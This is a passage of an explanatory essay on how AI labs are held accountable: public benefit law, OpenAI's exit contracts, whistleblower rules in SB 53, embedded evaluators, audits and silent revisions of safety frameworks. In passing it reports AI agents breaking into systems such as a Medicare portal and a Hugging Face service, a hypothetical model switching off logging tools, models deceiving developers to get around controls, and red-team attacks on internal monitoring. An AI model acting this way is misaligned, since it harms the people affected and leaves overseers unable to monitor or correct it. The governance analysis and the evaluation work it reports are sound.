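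The pressure came from a government customer rather than investors, and Google had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms. The episode is still relevant to boards because DeepMind had a written commitment and a sympathetic leader, but nobody outside Google's management could enforce the commitment, so it ended when management changed its mind. Anthropic's management chose to refuse, so the company's trust didn't have to enforce anything.

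### Who can enforce a public benefit

Discovery Loop, the company Dean is starting with an investment from Google, is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic and OpenAI Group, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Delaware law, which governs both labs, requires directors of a public benefit corporation to consider its shareholders, the people it materially affects and its public purpose. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get. A director meets this duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

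Almost any decision the directors made about Heron would survive a legal challenge. They could delay it for a year because it might be dangerous, or launch it tomorrow because a careful lab needs revenue to stay ahead of careless ones. The law protects them from shareholders if they delay and from nearly everybody if they launch.

The wording of the charter makes little difference. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), and a later version referred to humanity's long-term benefit instead. A court could hardly decide whether a particular model met either standard, especially since the benefit might take decades to appear.

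Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% was worth about $22 billion, so before the listing only the largest holders could have sued. Now about 24,000 shares are enough. That makes a lawsuit far more practical, but the only people who can enforce this duty to the public still profit when the share price rises. The trust's single share, which has no claim on profits, probably wouldn't qualify it to sue.

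Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also supervise it. They can go to court if the foundation neglects its mission, and they obtained specific promises that they can check, such as who chairs the safety committee. They don't own shares, and they can demand documents. But they are elected politicians with small staffs and many other charities to watch, and OpenAI is one of California's most important companies. They would also have to discover the neglect, and the safety committee's deliberations are secret.

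## How staff, outside evaluators and laws bring information out

An attorney general can't act on a problem inside a lab until she learns of it. An employee might tell her, an outside evaluator might publish a report, or a law might require the lab to tell her itself. The lab has some control over all of these sources, because it pays its employees, gives the evaluators access and writes its own reports.

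### OpenAI's exit contracts

Employees see more of a lab's work than any outsider does, though the lab decides which files they can open. They sign confidentiality agreements, so the lab also largely controls what they can publish. Labs pay employees partly in shares, and until May 2024 OpenAI used its employees' shares to control what they said after they left.

Vox reported that month that OpenAI made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the governance team, refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

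Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Chief executives often sign documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he was lying. But the threat of losing equity could still have kept former employees quiet, even though OpenAI never used the clause.

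Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. That July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

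### How unsold shares discourage criticism

Even without such a clause, a former employee can have a lot to lose. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and staff usually have to wait until the company arranges a sale to investors. The company decides who can take part and how much each person can sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two sales OpenAI had let former employees sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million. OpenAI then promised to treat both groups equally.

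Suppose an engineer leaves Heron's lab with $3 million of vested shares and wants to write about the logging tool. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would find a reason to exclude her from future share sales. If shares she can't sell for years are worth only half as much to her, speaking out costs her $150,000 on average (0.1 × $1.5 million). If she also expects a scandal to reduce the company's value by 2%, she loses roughly another $60,000. She has to guess whether the company would punish her, even though nobody has threatened her and it may not intend to.

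A stock market listing removes part of this problem. Once the waiting period after Anthropic's November listing ends, its former employees can sell their shares through a broker without asking anyone, though the shares will still lose value if news about the company is bad enough. People who haven't yet earned their shares forfeit them by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did.

### What the law protects

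In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

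The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. But the signatories had good reason to make it, because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

California met some of these requests in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or threats to stop certain employees from reporting violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who files one.

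SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who noticed Heron's disabled logging tool might not qualify, although other California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not conversations with journalists or outside evaluators.

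### Three dismissals

That omission became important around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent that person disappearing messages.

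OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had acknowledged, but declined to give details, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

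Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang as saying the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why".

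Outsiders can't tell who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many security-conscious people use them by default. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to keep the details private, but its silence probably frightened the remaining staff more than a precise accusation would have. Employees who don't know exactly which secret a colleague revealed can't tell what to avoid, so their safest course is to say as little as possible to any outside evaluator.

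### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised, as Amodei had, to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the access of an employee. The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, cites two people who said that as of 5 October both labs were still seeking strict control over publication. The labs feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals, and one idea was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work.

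Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

A week later, Anthropic published the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are a large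 improvement on those for METR's review of the August risk report, when Anthropic had a veto.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also describes what each assessor will examine.

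| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of an employee | No veto, narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality but not for being unfavourable |
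| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and documents | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI can decide in advance which questions an assessor investigates, which limits the assessor much more than redacting a few sentences would. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists checking whether a lab does so among the purposes of embedded evaluation.

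The assessors will also struggle to find problems that nobody tells them about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to volunteer information after the October dismissals.

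Suppose that over lunch an approved engineer tells an assessor that Heron has been switching off logging tools for months. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor can publish this only if the lab formally confirms it or the assessor establishes it independently. If the lab won't confirm it, the assessor can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. This is useful because readers who can see the refusal can draw their own conclusions from it, as Grossman's apple buyers could.

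OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article also pointed out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

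Reuters found that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on that break-in and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. The researchers said the main conclusions had survived. OpenAI therefore did some of what Google's reviewers did to the recommendation paper, but this report had outside authors who could have objected publicly.

### Who pays the evaluators

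Donations fund METR, which accepts no money from AI companies or their employees but does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. According to its list of updates, it received funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single lab can bankrupt it by withholding a contract.

A lab can still refuse to give METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, but it acknowledges that its reliance on good relations with them influenced the process. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the companies don't pay its staff.

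Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some reason not to alarm them. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### The case for audits and what they cost

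Brundage and colleagues argue that the public can't rely on transparency alone, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Shareholders have the same problem with a company's accounts, and they solve it by relying on an auditor who has seen the confidential records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole AI company in this way, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The wider scope matters because even a flawless test of Heron wouldn't show whether the lab acts on the results.

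They define four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so even a good audit of a leading lab would leave it some room to mislead its auditor.

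Their safeguards include published financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. Standard terms are meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, a form of best-of-N selection applied to people. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault in Heron, and their mistakes are independent. If the lab can read all three reviews and choose which one to publish, it has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a clean review to publish. Anthropic's least trusted evaluators currently need its permission to publish, so it could in principle select reviews this way, although nothing suggests that it has.

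These safeguards can exclude qualified auditors, because few people understand advanced models well enough to audit them and many of those people have worked at a lab. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI complaining that his team was becoming an advocacy arm, now works at METR. A waiting period might have kept METR from hiring someone who knows how a lab reviews its research.

Each additional auditor also increases the risk that secrets will leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an audit team see the most valuable secrets, and that they do so on site. They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if the field grows faster than its standards, and propose a body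 to inspect the auditors.

Several people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if labs followed its advice. The proposals therefore deserve careful scrutiny, but the writers' experience trying to audit labs probably made them better.

### What California and the EU require

The advantage of reporting laws is that a lab can't simply opt out. Taxpayers fund the officials who enforce these laws, and companies pay for their own compliance. But the lab still writes the reports, and much of what it writes goes to officials rather than the public.

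SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

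| Subject | SB 53 | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| New model | Publish a report by the time of release, including a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Send a report to the AI Office by the time of release, or slightly later in some cases |
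| Serious incidents | Tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. This fills a gap left by published system cards, since a lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

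SB 53's definitions leave out a great deal. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The incidents developers must report mostly involve death, injury or harm of that size. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agent could therefore break into the Medicare portal without clearly triggering the 15-day reporting deadline. A chatbot that flatters vulnerable users would fit the definition even less.

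The public sees little of what the emergency office receives. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office publishes only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. In Europe, companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Neither set of rules gives outsiders a clear right to investigate. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits, but California's legislature dropped the requirement. The European code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what that means. They add that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

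SB 53 also requires each large developer to follow its own framework. This can make existing promises more reliable, but it can also encourage companies to promise less. A lab that stops testing after nine days breaks the law if its framework promised 30, but probably doesn't if the framework promised only "appropriate" testing. A duty to publish results can also discourage testing, as the economic models predict.

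Lawsuits can uncover information that the reporting rules miss. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The state may be counting differently, and OpenAI can contest the figure, but the company will now have to answer questions about incidents it didn't choose to publish.

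### Promises to the White House

Companies made many of their safety promises before any law required them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangers and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of these promises the companies could show they had kept.

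They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models internally. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average in that area was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

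All 16 companies had reported what their models could do. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, got credit for giving trust and safety teams enough authority or resources. This roughly fits the multitask problem, since customers notice a model's abilities but not an internal team's authority.

The study measures published evidence of good conduct rather than conduct itself. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't publish how gets a zero, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI ranked first on evidence from a period in which it disbanded its Superalignment team and compressed its testing of GPT-4o into about a week. A yes-or-no indicator for internal testing gives a company the same point whether it tests for nine days or 90.

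### Promises that change quietly

A company can also comply with its own safety policy by changing the policy. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without doing everything it had originally promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. Its main version history didn't explicitly mention that it had dropped the promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

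*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often AI developers fail to mention material changes when they revise their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every available version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a danger threshold, how binding a promise was, or what would happen after a bad result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about it.

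Some accounts mention a general type of change, such as "less prescriptive safeguards", without identifying the promise that moved or the direction. Zhu therefore calculates two rates:

strict rate = (unannounced + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = unannounced changes / all material changes

Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were unannounced and another 134 were only partly announced. The share unannounced is 64% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). xAI published no account of its other four revisions.

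| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |

Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold partly by the pace of AI progress, giving twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. It later removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. It later made this discretionary, and its 12-item changelog doesn't include the change.

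Companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. One would expect this if they were managing their reputations, but Zhu doesn't infer intent, and changelog writers may simply be proudest of what they added.

Zhu also found that 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. If those count as changes too, the share falls to about 48%. Some weakening may also be sensible, as when a company drops a test that turned out to be useless.

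The coding is seriously limited because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no other human coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models judged whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, they agreed with Zhu's codes less often than researchers normally require. But their strict rates were only three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's on the same sample, so the broad result doesn't depend on which model did the coding.

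Anthropic has gone further than the others by publishing marked-up versions showing every change for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. That would take them little work, since they know what they changed.

### Better conduct or better documents

Required reports and public ratings may lead labs to behave better, or only to describe what they already do better. Zhu found no sign that SB 53's requirement to justify changes made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, so companies don't seem to have rushed to weaken their commitments once they became enforceable. With so few revisions, both differences could easily be due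 to chance.

Outside criticism can improve documents. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A better argument that the risk is low is useful to readers, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Improvements in disclosure can also be temporary. Zhu notes that scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, rose at first and then declined.

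Some of the evidence is about what labs did. OpenAI dropped its exit contracts within days of a news story about them. Anthropic's terms for METR became more generous while evaluators were pressing for independence, though the company may have been moving in that direction anyway.

Public disclosure has a longer record in other industries, with mixed results. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about a fifth. A 2019 reanalysis attributed much of that fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. When New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgeons' death rates, David Dranove and three other economists found that surgeons became more reluctant to operate on very sick patients, some of whom did worse as a result. Similarly, an AI lab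 rated on its test results could protect its rating by choosing easier tests.

Letting outsiders look for faults that engineers can then repair is probably the most direct way to improve conduct. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Whether the companies fixed those weaknesses matters more than how well they described them, and METR could check by repeating the attacks.
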